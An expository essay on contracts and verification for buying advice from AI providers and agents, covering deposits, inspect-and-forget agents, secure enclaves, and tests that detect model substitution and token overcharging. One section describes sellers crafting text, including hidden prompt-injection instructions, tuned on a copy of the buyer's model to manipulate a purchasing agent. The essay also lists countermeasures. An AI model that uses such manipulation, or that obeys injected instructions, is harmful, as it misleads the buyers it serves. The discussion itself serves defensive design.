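An update to the underlying AI model also makes an old record less useful, whereas a deposit covers the forecasts the company makes this year, whichever model produced them. Insisting on the old model may not solve the problem, because an unchanged model can also go out of date. One large staker in the Numerai discussion said that old models with a proven record had done worst during a period of losses. The same staker had lost heavily on predictions bought from the top of the leaderboard, although another participant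 replied that some people had made a fortune that way.

Numerai keeps each model's scores permanently, but participants can start a new record by creating a new model. They can also run several models at once and stake most of their money on the one that seems best. The size of the stake gives the fund some information about a model with no history, but it can be misleading, as the 15 large accounts show.

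### False claims and who holds the deposit

If the importer decides whether the advice failed and also keeps the forfeited deposit, it has a reason to report failures that did not happen. Suppose it does so after one good year in five. The skilled company's chance of losing its deposit rises from 10% to 28%, and the unskilled company's from 40% to 52%. With a $10,000 fee and no research costs, the range of deposits that only the skilled company would accept shrinks from about $22,000–$67,000 to about $17,500–$30,300. If the skilled company also spends $6,000 on research, it accepts a deposit of at most about $12,000, which is too small to deter the unskilled company, so no deposit separates the two.

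Disputes about shipping are simple to settle because port records show when a container arrived, and the contract can make those records the only evidence. A dispute about whether a legal opinion was careless would need a judge or an arbitrator, whose fees could easily exceed the deposit.

Destroying the deposit removes the buyer's reason to lie, but also the buyer's compensation. Numerai is both the buyer and the judge in its tournament, so it has good reason to burn the money. Its stakes sit in a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that releases money according to fixed rules. The program checks each participant's claim against the results that Numerai posts, but it cannot check whether Numerai calculated those results correctly. A burn also makes the remaining NMR slightly scarcer, and the balances listed in Numerai's *NMR token data* include the company's own holdings,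 so Numerai still gains from a burn, though probably very little.

For other kinds of advice, it is usually safer for a third party to hold the deposit. A buyer who holds it may refuse to return it, and a seller who only promises to pay may have no money when payment is due. Alternatively, an insurer can take on the seller's promise, as with commercial AI warranties.

### Bonds for AI agents

AI agents already take part in Numerai's tournament. Hedgeweek reports that outside agents can do research, build models and submit predictions on their own, and that they had used the interface for this in more than 100,000 sessions. That figure does not show how many agents there were or how many of them staked anything.

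Recent proposals would extend such arrangements to agents that trade with one another. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard proposed in August 2025, sets up public registries for agents' identities, their reputations and others' checks of their work. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents issue their own identities and, when they have no money, stake their reputation as collateral. It also proposes a separate reputation for each kind of task, so an agent good at reviewing code would not automatically seem good at writing.

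Staking a reputation adds little to the threat sellers already face of losing future customers. A new agent has no reputation to stake, and one that is about to abandon its identity loses nothing by ruining its reputation. The seller's loss of reputation also does not compensate the buyer for bad advice.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) focuses on this weakness. In its model, a good reputation brings an agent more business, which also increases what the agent could gain by cheating everyone at once. The problem arises when reputation affects future demand, a single act of cheating can be very profitable, and identities are easy to abandon and replace. The paper proposes a stake that grows with the agent's volume of business.

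The earlier figures show why a fixed deposit would not be enough. Suppose the forecasting company serves ten importers, spends $6,000 a year on research for each, and has put down a single $25,000 deposit. Switching all ten to a cheap model would save it $60,000 a year. If the switch raised its chance of failing the test by 30 percentage points, its expected loss would rise by only $7,500. With ten separate deposits, the expected loss would rise by $75,000, so cheating would no longer pay. But an honest company that uses one model for all ten importers could then lose $250,000 because of a single strike.

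## Can a buyer inspect advice before paying for it?

A deposit helps only after advice has failed. A buyer would rather read the advice first and pay only if it looks useful, but a buyer who has read it no longer needs to pay (the disclosure paradox). Sellers found partial ways around this long before AI. AI agents offer a new one because, unlike people, they can be made to forget what they have read.

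### Free samples

A free sample works like a very short track record, so ten free forecasts prove little. A sample can also raise the price without showing any skill. *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to update a firewall. If the right choice is worth $1,000 and the manager is already 90% sure which choice is right, a test that settles the question is worth at most $100.

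The seller thinks the manager is as likely to be right as wrong. It first offers a free, imperfect test, which either proves the manager right or lowers the manager's confidence to 50%. In the second case, a decisive test is worth $500 to the manager, and the seller charges that much. The manager thinks there is a 20% chance of this, and so expects to pay $100 on average. If the seller is right about the odds, the chance is 56% and the average payment is $278. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez conclude that a ban on free samples can sometimes protect buyers.

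### Selling in pieces

In their model, a seller who agrees with the buyer about the odds gains nothing by selling in stages. But nobody in the model doubts the seller's competence. In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) study an agent who can prove her competence to a firm but risks getting nothing for the proof once the firm has seen it. They show when she does best to give away part of the proof and sell the rest bit by bit. In *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme (2012) found that if buyers can walk away at any time, a seller sometimes needs several rounds of partial disclosure, with payments in between, to maximize revenue.

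A small example shows why stages help. Suppose the importer thinks a forecasting company has a one-in-three chance of being skilled. The importer would gain $100,000 by hiring a skilled company and lose $100,000 by hiring an unskilled one, so without proof it hires nobody. A decisive test, which only a skilled company can pass, is worth a third of $100,000, or about $33,300, to the importer. The importer has to pay before the test, so the company collects that amount whether it passes or fails.

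The company could instead start with a free, easier test, which a skilled company always passes and an unskilled one passes half the time. A company that passes is 50% likely to be skilled, so the decisive test is now worth $50,000. Because only half of unskilled companies get that far, more of the money goes to skilled ones. Adding a second easy test, for which the importer pays $25,000, increases their share further.

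| Tests | Skilled company earns | Unskilled company earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive test only | $33,300 | $33,300 |
| Free easy test, then decisive test | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Free easy test, paid easy test, then decisive test | $58,300 | $20,800 |

The importer pays the same on average in every row. If the company divides the paid part into ever smaller steps, a skilled company's income rises towards $69,000, well below the $100,000 its proof is worth. Hörner and Skrzypacz likewise find that the agent gets only part of the information's value unless a third party takes part in the sale.

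An unskilled company still expects to earn about $21,000 in the last row, so it has a good reason to apply. The example also relies on tests that a skilled company never fails, which are impossible for most forecasts because luck affects the results. A seller also cannot divide a tip that is just the name of one late ship.

### Threatening to tell a rival

An inventor can also reveal the whole idea to a buyer and threaten to sell it to competing buyers if the first one uses it without paying. *Reselling Information* (2020) describes a model of this by James Anton and Dennis Yao (1994), in which the inventor commits to carrying out the threat. Suppose an idea is worth $10 million to a firm that has it to itself, but only $3 million to each of two firms that share it. The first firm will then pay up to $7 million to keep its rival from learning the idea.

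The threat has no force when the buyer does not care who else knows. An importer that has already rerouted its order loses nothing if a competitor also hears about the late ship. The threat has more force for stock tips, because a second trader would cut the first one's profit by about 53%, by the formula given earlier for traders who share a signal. But the first trader could buy the shares before the seller found anyone else to tell.

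### An agent that reads and forgets

The LessWrong post *Reinforcement Learning from Information Bazaar Feedback* attributes the disclosure paradox to people being unable to commit to forgetting what they inspect. It mentions John Wentworth's suggestion that buyers could decide while on a drug that blocks long-term memory. A language model can forget without a drug, because it keeps nothing from a document once the surrounding software deletes the text.

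In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in a simulated market. The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models, and each passage had a fixed price based on how often other researchers cited the paper's first author. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, and sellers' agents replied with the full text of passages and their prices. The buyer's software narrowed these down to three, and a language model read them and decided which to buy. The market then erased the rejected passages from the agent's memory. Before writing its answer, the agent could ask follow-up questions based on what it had bought.

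The models of the time made some odd choices. When Rahaman and colleagues offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 sometimes bought both. It stopped when the prompt had it simulate a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. When one rewording cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes, and the debate helped Llama 2 only somewhat. Llama 2 also tended to avoid very cheap passages, as if a low price meant low quality. The order of the passages affected both models and, slightly, GPT-4.

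Inspection still helped. Each question had one passage that was certain to answer it. Agents that read the text bought only that passage more often than agents that saw just the titles, by about 18% with Llama 2, 17% with GPT-4 and 5% with GPT-3.5. Part of Llama 2's improvement came from no longer buying other passages alongside the right one.

In tests with Llama 2, answer quality also rose as the budget grew from $10 to $200 in the market's play money. The average passage cost about $10. Without inspection, quality stopped improving once an agent had spent about $50. With inspection, agents got better answers for the same spending, especially when they spent more. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a check of 50 judgements it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

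These models are long out of date, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. A more lasting limitation is that the market made inspection easy. The researchers generated each question from a passage that was for sale, so a good answer always existed, and recognising it required judging relevance rather than making a prediction.

### Forgetting as a move in a game

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, work out how forgetting affects both sides' incentives. They start with a game in which players remember everything, then give one player an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. After taking it, the player must act the same way in situations they can no longer tell apart. The player cannot recover the memories later, and everyone else can see that the player took the pill.

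In one version of the disclosure paradox, a spy offers the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays first, perhaps through an intermediary, and then checks the list. If it does not want the list, it takes a pill to forget the names and gets its money back.

The same scheme would work for a shipping tip. Suppose the importer puts $2,000 in escrow and its agent reads that a ship is certain to be late. Ordering a backup then saves the importer $6,000. If the agent could remember the tip after a refund, the importer would always ask for one, so the seller would never show the tip. If the agent must forget the tip to get a refund, an importer that takes its money back has only its original 30% estimate, orders no backup and gains nothing. If it keeps the tip, it gains $4,000 after paying the seller. The importer therefore pays only for useful tips.

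Schlegel and Sun add that the buyer could make the seller take the pill too, so that the seller cannot pass the information on. This would work less well with an AI adviser, because a company that deleted a forecast could run its system again and get much the same forecast within minutes.

### Deals inside secure hardware

Letting a buyer's agent inspect advice and then forget it works only if the seller can be sure the agent has forgotten. In the simulated market, the operator controlled the agents' memory, so sellers had to trust the operator. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose instead using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its data even from the machine's owner. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it is running.

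An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into this environment, and the investor gives its agent a spending limit. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor, and otherwise it deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. The deal creates an extra $600,000, which the agents in the model split equally, so the inventor receives $700,000 and the investor keeps $300,000. Without protection, the inventor would reveal nothing and make $400,000 alone. Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that misjudge the price. In one of their examples, with the spending limit, the investor can tolerate errors 50% larger before it stops gaining from the arrangement.

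A seller could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement without revealing anything else, but the buyer has to know what to ask. If the seller proves only that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, a buyer expecting a forklift could receive an elephant.

Secure hardware is not perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that recover secrets from a processor's timing and its patterns of memory use. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each has an independent chance p of leaving evidence, and all of them pay a penalty of C when any one does, theft does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

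k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]/(1 − p)ᵏ.

With a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 million, and three providers together can protect a secret worth $21 million. A single shipping tip is worth far less, but a provider that handled thousands of tips could steal them all at once.

Even if deletion works perfectly, an agent's request to buy advice can reveal what the advice says. The importer orders a backup only if it is warned, so it would pay only for a warning. If its agent asks for permission to spend $2,000 on a tip about the Rotterdam shipment, the importer can guess what the tip is and order the backup without paying. The agent therefore needs authority to buy before it starts reading, like the investor's agent with its spending limit.

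The agents must also respond sensibly to evidence of security. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), ten language models acted for inventors whose potential buyer had asked about the invention. Another model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.303 |
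| The environment is secure | 0.445 |
| It is secure, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is secure, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by almost half. A failed check made all ten models more guarded. A passed check made seven models more open and three less open, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by about 71%. All 2,000 runs used ordinary computers and made-up check results, so they show how the models react to evidence but not how well the hardware works. Agents like these could reveal secrets to a buyer who only claims to be secure, or withhold them from one who has proved it.

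### What the agent can and cannot judge

An inspecting agent can tell whether advice is relevant and whether its reasoning is coherent. It can look up a port notice that the seller cites. It can also search the importer's own messages and decline a tip that the importer's contact at the port has already sent. A seller's good track record doesn't show whether the importer already has the information.

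But a buyer cannot tell whether a forecast will come true by reading it. If a skilled company and an unskilled one both give a shipment a 90% chance of being late, the two forecasts may look identical. Paying according to how useful a forecast looks can even encourage sellers to exaggerate. A believable 50% warning is worth $1,000 to the importer and a believable 90% warning is worth $5,000, so a seller who knows nothing would always say 90%. Payment for forecasts should therefore still depend on the outcome, through a proper scoring rule or a deposit. Inspection is more useful for evidence and analysis that the agent can check on the spot.

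A seller can also mislead the agent by leaving things out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that applies to a shipment with a 10% chance of being late. News of a broken crane raises the chance to 40%, but news that the port has a spare lowers it to 20%. If the buyer values information by the logarithmic scoring rule, the first fact alone looks about seven times as valuable as the two together, so a seller who knows both will mention only the broken crane.

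Their remedy is to let the inspecting agent return to the market to buy information about the offer itself. Another seller could then earn money by pointing out the spare crane. The agent keeps this information for the final decision, because a fact that corrects an offer may also suggest a better choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before knowing what sellers will offer, a buyer can expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other in which each decision uses only the information bought for it. They have built a working server but report no experiments. The procedure helps only if another seller knows the missing fact and can supply it cheaply.

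### Writing for the inspecting model

The passages in the 2024 market came from papers written for other researchers, but a real seller would have strong reason to write text that persuades a buyer's agent. The effects of order and price in that market, and the models' acceptance of an unsupported claim of security, suggest that wording and presentation could sway an agent without improving the advice. A seller could also hide instructions to the model in the text, an attack known as prompt injection.

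An AI company can easily look for such weaknesses if it knows which model the importer uses. It can write 1,000 versions of a tip, test them on its own copy of the model and send the version that the model is most likely to buy. The importer can make this harder by keeping its choice of model secret, shuffling the order of offers and having a second model check the first one's purchases. It can also record every tip it buys and stop inspecting offers from sellers whose tips look good but turn out badly.

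## How can a buyer make a provider run the AI model it has promised?

An importer's agent can read a forecast before buying it, but usually cannot tell from the text which AI model wrote it. A provider can therefore prove its skill with a strong model during a trial and switch to a cheaper one once the contract starts. It can also send just one request in ten to the cheaper model, which still saves money and is much harder to notice.

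Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found signs of such model substitution among unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models without the developers' permission. They tested 24 connections to models from three resellers, and 11 gave replies that did not match the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers.

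A failed match does not prove fraud. These sellers had little reputation to lose. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, and four of the 17 have since closed. An established AI company has more future business at stake, so it is probably less tempted to substitute another model.

### Paying for success

Suppose a provider has a strong model that completes 90% of a buyer's tasks and costs 5 cents per task to run, and a weak model that completes 60% and costs 1 cent. The buyer can see whether a task succeeded but not which model attempted it. At a flat price of 10 cents, the provider earns 5 cents with the strong model and 9 cents with the weak one. A higher flat price doesn't help, because the weak model still costs 4 cents less to run.

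If the buyer instead pays w cents for each success and nothing for a failure, the provider does at least as well with the strong model when

0.9w − 5 ≥ 0.6w − 1, which means w ≥ 13.3.

The buyer then pays an average of 0.9 × 13.3 = 12 cents per task, and 7 cents of that is the provider's profit. If the buyer offered less, the provider would no longer choose the strong model.

This profit can make the strong model too expensive. The strong model gets 0.3 more successes per task than the weak one. A buyer who could see which model ran would pay 4 cents more for it, which is worthwhile if a success is worth more than 13.3 cents. Without seeing which model ran, the buyer pays 11 cents more, so a success has to be worth at least 36.7 cents. If a success is worth 25 cents, the buyer does better to pay 1 cent for the weak model.

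A penalty for failure would solve this. If the provider received 6.33 cents for a success and paid 7 cents for a failure, it would break even with either model, and a slightly larger gap between the two payments would make it prefer the strong one. But many providers will not accept a contract that could leave them owing money. Without a penalty, a company that has only the weak model can also sign and expect to earn 7 cents per task, so the contract discourages switching but does not keep out unskilled sellers.

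### Why the best contract resembles a statistical test

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, introduced contracts for AI-generated text in which an automatic evaluator scores each answer and the buyer announces in advance what it will pay for each score. They proved that the cheapest contract pays a sum of money multiplied by the result of a statistical test of whether the provider used the strong model.

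Suppose the buyer pays B whenever a test indicates the strong model. The test does so with probability t if the strong model ran and probability f if the weak one did. Using the strong model raises the provider's expected income by B(t − f), which has to cover the extra cost c. The smallest payment that works is therefore

B = c/(t − f), and the average payment is tB = c/(1 − f/t).

In the example, the test is whether the task succeeded, so t is 0.9, f is 0.6 and c is 4 cents. This again gives a payment of 13.3 cents per success, or 12 cents on average. The test with the smallest ratio of false positives to true positives, f/t, gives the buyer the lowest average payment.

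The closer the models' success rates are, the more the buyer must pay per success, regardless of how hard the tasks are. If the weak model succeeded 80% of the time, the payment per success would have to triple to 40 cents. Saig and colleagues saw the same pattern with three sizes of the CodeLlama model. The easier of two sets of programming problems required higher payments because the models' success rates on it were closer. They also calculated that payments rise by about 15% when the buyer knows only an upper limit on the provider's costs.

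Testing several tasks together distinguishes the strong model from the weak one more accurately than testing one. If the buyer pays only when all ten tasks in a batch succeed, the provider earns the payment 35% of the time with the strong model and 0.6% of the time with the weak one. On average, a payment of $1.44 per successful batch covers the cost of running the strong model but not the weak one, and the buyer's average cost falls from 12 cents per task to 5. But even with the strong model, the provider earns nothing from about two batches in three. Once it learns that a task has failed, it also has no reason to use the strong model for the rest of the batch.

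### When a better evaluation is worth buying

Evaluating an answer well can cost more than the answer itself. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) lets the buyer start with a cheap check and use its result to decide whether to pay for a better one. The paper uses data on three OpenAI models' answers to 805 prompts. The cheap check was free and tested whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. In the expensive check, people compared the answer with one from another model, GPT-4 Turbo. The paper assumes that an answer people preferred was worth $2 to the buyer.

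Under the best contract, the buyer pays 3 cents for each long answer without inspecting it. The buyer inspects short answers and pays 47 cents for each one that beats GPT-4 Turbo's. These payments make it worthwhile for the provider to run GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract with a fixed evaluation. Length helps the buyer infer which model was used, partly because the cheaper GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers. A provider could instruct GPT-4o mini to be brief, and the buyer would then have to recalculate the payments.

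The study also covered 500 software bugs. Each repair got two quick tests, and the buyer could choose to run eight more. If the extra tests are cheap, the buyer should run them on repairs that passed both quick tests. If they cost more, the buyer should run them only on repairs that failed both, and if they are very expensive, the buyer should skip them.

Random checks look even cheaper. If a reliable check costs 10 cents, the buyer could check one task in ten and pay $1.33 for each success it finds. The provider's expected income would be the same as before, and checking would cost an average of 1 cent per task. In theory the buyer could check one task in a thousand and pay $133 per success found, but few providers would accept that gamble, and the buyer could save $133 by quietly skipping a check. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues therefore also study contracts in which a check can only reduce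 the payment.

### Choosing the model and the effort

A provider can also cut costs by making the same model think less. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes how Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to letting the model determine how long to think and setting the default effort level to medium. These changes were meant to make the tool faster and more economical, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that they also raised the provider's profit. A test of which model was running would not have detected them.

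In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) analyse a provider that receives a share of the value of its results, then secretly chooses both a model and a number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens, but by less and less. The provider stops when its share of the improvement no longer covers the cost of another token, so a provider with a smaller share uses fewer tokens. The paper's figures for the 3B version of Llama 3.2 imply that a provider receiving the full value of its results would use about 800 tokens per mathematics problem and answer 78% correctly. With half the value, it would use about 660 tokens and answer 74% correctly.

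The share also has to be large enough to make the better model worth running.

| Cheaper and better model | Assumed cost ratio per token | Share needed, mathematics | Share needed, mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 4 | 37% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | 1.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 1.2 | 26% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 1.5 | No share is enough | No share is enough |

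Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the costs to produce a switch, so the percentages are illustrations, not market prices. In the last row, the provider would choose Llama even if it kept the full value of the results. DeepSeek can eventually solve 75% of the mathematics problems, against Llama's 50%, but it uses about 1,000 tokens before it gets any right. The extra tokens cost more than the improvement is worth, so the buyer has no good reason to insist on DeepSeek at these costs.

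### Buyers who can leave at any time

Most customers of AI services can cancel whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that, as a result, paying for each success can fail to make a provider use its stronger model. Suppose the customer leaves after the first success, for example because they need only one mathematical proof. The provider then receives one payment of 13.3 cents whichever model it uses. The strong model needs 1.11 attempts on average, at a cost of 5.6 cents, and the weak one needs 1.67 attempts, at a cost of 1.7 cents, so the provider uses the weak one. Paying only if every task succeeds also fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider never gets paid with either model and so uses the cheaper one.

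The proposed solution is to pay the provider a fixed sum at the end if the results are at least as likely under the strong model as under the weak one. In the example, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the strong model by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A provider therefore needs four successes to make up for one failure. The sum must be large enough that the provider does better by running the strong model, whatever rule the customer uses for leaving. The buyer must also check that the sum covers the provider's costs.

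Velasevic and colleagues applied this to two older Anthropic models on 50 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much. Because the success rates are so close, the earlier formula implies that a buyer using an ordinary success payment would pay nearly four times what Opus costs to run. The flaw in success payments also applies here, because Sonnet is more profitable if the buyer leaves after one success.

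These contracts work only if the buyer has enough bargaining power to set the terms. Some AI companies now charge by result, but many customers pay by the token or by the month and have to check the model in other ways.

### Testing which model answered

Counting successes is a slow way to catch a partial switch. If the provider sends one task in ten to the weak model, the success rate falls only from 90% to 87%. The buyer would need about 670 tasks to notice, by the formula used earlier for track records. Tests that examine the replies themselves can be much faster.

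*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for open models, which anyone can download. The auditor sends the provider 200 ordinary requests and uses its own copy of the promised model to calculate how unlikely that model would be to give each reply. Honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the replies as a group look most typical. It then counts the replies that still look very unusual and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain.

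The table shows how often the test caught a provider that replaced one reply in ten.

| Promised model | Replacement | Short replies | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
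| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, caught none of the switches to the main replacement models. But when the replacement was the developer's own version of the previous model, the new test caught at most 7% of cases with longer replies, even if a quarter of the replies came from the replacement.

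Across 26 connections that the researchers classed as honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. At that rate, a provider audited monthly would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an alarm is a reason to test again rather than cancel the contract.

The test does not work for closed models such as Claude, because the auditor needs its own copy of the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a test that asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour. Models differ in which answers they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can be used to identify the model. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 5,000 collected from the developer.

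Miao and colleagues tested this on 16 models, with each posing as each of the others. For the four models whose costs they analysed, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Collecting the original fingerprint cost at most 96 cents. These results are for complete replacement, which is easier to detect than partial replacement. A seller could also recognise the odd questions and send only those to the real model. The method can check only resellers, because it uses the developer's own service as the standard of comparison.

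Honest changes can cause false alarms here too, because a hidden instruction or a new setting may alter a model's choices. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that is less prone to this error. After a small change in temperature, the test estimated that another model had written 4% of the replies. After a complete replacement, it estimated 53%, so it distinguished the two cases but greatly underestimated the extent of the replacement.

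*AgentProv* (2026) tests for model substitution in systems that use tools by examining which tools the model chooses rather than what it writes. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions tested.

An importer may be unable to use any of these tests. It sends shipment details to the forecasting company and receives a probability, so it cannot ask the underlying model to pick a colour. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders typically see only a fixed interface and cannot control the prompts. The importer would need the company to give an auditor access to the model, but a dishonest company could connect the auditor to a better model than the one it uses for the importer's forecasts.

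### Overcharging by the token

A provider can run the promised model and still overcharge. Many services bill by the token, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A provider that generated "shipment" as one token could report "ship" and "ment" and bill for two. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this can be profitable even if the provider must disclose the probability its model gave each possible next token. Finding the believable split with the most tokens is computationally hard, but a simple shortcut finds splits with enough tokens to make money.

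The provider can also make its answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests five ways to do this, and all of them raised the bill substantially while leaving the answers about as useful. It proposes a simple check in which the customer adds its own request for a longer answer. If the answer hardly grows, the provider has probably lengthened it already.

According to *Token Inflation* (2026), such checks discourage overcharging but cannot guarantee a correct bill, because the provider controls much of the evidence. A fixed price per answer would remove the reason to inflate the token count, but it would also reward the provider for cutting quality to save money, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say subscriptions do.

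### Hardware attestation, proofs and reruns

*Token Inflation* concludes that stronger guarantees need evidence of the computation itself. The secure hardware described earlier can provide such evidence. The developer publishes a short code calculated from the model's file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The hardware calculates the code for the model it has loaded and signs it together with each answer. The buyer then checks the signature and compares the two codes. Unlike a test on 200 requests, this can cover every answer, so it would also expose a provider that replaced one reply in a thousand. The buyer has to trust the hardware's maker, and the provider has to cooperate.

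With a cryptographic proof, the buyer does not need to trust the hardware. The provider commits to a particular model by publishing a code for it, then proves mathematically that running this model on the buyer's request produces the answer. Some proofs do this without revealing the model. However, proving a computation takes far more work than performing it, which is a serious problem for large models.

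A simpler method is to have a trusted third party rerun a random sample of requests on the promised model. The results may differ slightly from the provider's even if the provider is honest, because the same model can produce different text on different serving software, so the third party has to decide how much difference to allow. It also needs access to the model.

These methods can prove that the promised model produced the importer's forecast, but not that the model predicts delays well. If a trial has shown that the system forecasts well, proof that the same system is still running makes the trial more relevant to this year's forecasts. The proof has to cover the whole system, because the forecasting company could keep the model but replace a paid shipping database with a free web search. Even an unchanged system can get worse if carriers change their routes, so the importer still has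 to compare the forecasts with actual arrival times.

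## How can advice be paid for when its outcome is unseen or changed by the advice?

An importer can compare a delay forecast with the ship's arrival time because the ship arrives whatever the forecast was. Other advice is harder to check. If a company recommends one of two routes, the importer never learns what would have happened on the other. Some forecasts change the event they describe, and a legal opinion may not be tested for years, if ever.

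### When the buyer sees only the option it chose

Suppose an importer can send a shipment by an express route, which has a 60% chance of arriving on time, or a slow route, which has a 5% chance. Only the forecasting company knows these figures. The importer asks the company for both probabilities, uses the route with the higher reported probability, and pays for that route's forecast by the quadratic scoring rule with a unit of $1.

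If the company is honest, the importer uses the express route and the company expects to earn 76 cents. If the company claims that the express route is never on time, the importer uses the slow route and the company expects to earn 95 cents, because a shipment that is almost certain to be late is easy to predict. Nobody tests the false claim, since nothing travels by the express route. If a late shipment costs $10,000, the lie earns the company an extra 19 cents and costs the importer $5,500 on average.

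Paying an expert only for improving on a baseline forecast does not stop the expert from gaining by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a firm choosing between solar and wind energy. The firm initially thinks solar has a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind a two-in-five chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three. If the expert reports this honestly, the firm invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast has not improved. If the expert is honest about solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the firm invests in solar and pays the expert for correcting the solar forecast.

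In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that no scoring formula makes complete honesty the expert's single best choice if the buyer always follows a fixed rule, such as taking the option with the best forecast.

Chen and colleagues analyse a solution in which the buyer chooses partly at random. Every option must have some chance of being used, and the buyer divides each score by that chance. Suppose the importer uses the better-looking route 90% of the time and the other 10%. The score for the less likely route is then multiplied by ten when the importer tests it. On average, the company earns what it would have earned if the importer had tested both routes, which is $1.71 for honest forecasts and $1.35 for the lie about the express route.

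Getting honest advice this way means the importer must sometimes make a bad choice. Using the slow route one time in ten costs it an average of $550 per shipment. Using it one time in 100 costs only $55, but a $1 score on the slow route then becomes a $100 payment. The importer will also want to ignore a draw that selects the slow route, so the company needs a way to check that it follows the draw. Random choice is more practical for someone with hundreds of shipments than for a firm that will build one power plant.

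### Selling the adviser a share of the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a buyer that only wants the best recommendation can give or sell shares in its own project to the expert instead of randomising.

Suppose each share pays $1 if the shipment is on time. The importer sells the first share for one cent, the second for two cents and so on up to $1, and follows the company's recommendation. If the company recommends the express route, it buys shares until the price reaches 60 cents, which reveals its forecast of a 60% chance of on-time arrival, and expects a profit of $17.70. If it recommends the slow route, it stops buying at five cents and expects a profit of 10 cents.

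Under ordinary scoring with the quadratic rule, the curve of expected pay described earlier is as high for a certain failure as for a certain success. With shares, expected pay only rises as success becomes more likely, so the company and the importer both want success.

These contracts can reward honesty about the recommendation and its expected value to the buyer, but not about other features of the outcome, such as how widely arrival times vary. Any extra reward for predicting those features correctly would again give the expert a reason to recommend options with predictable outcomes. With several experts, the buyer also has to stop them from betting against the project, since an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend options that are likely to fail.

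A company that knows only that the express route is usually better would also earn $17.70. The importer can charge the company a fixed fee of that size without affecting its recommendation, but the company must then be able to bear a loss.

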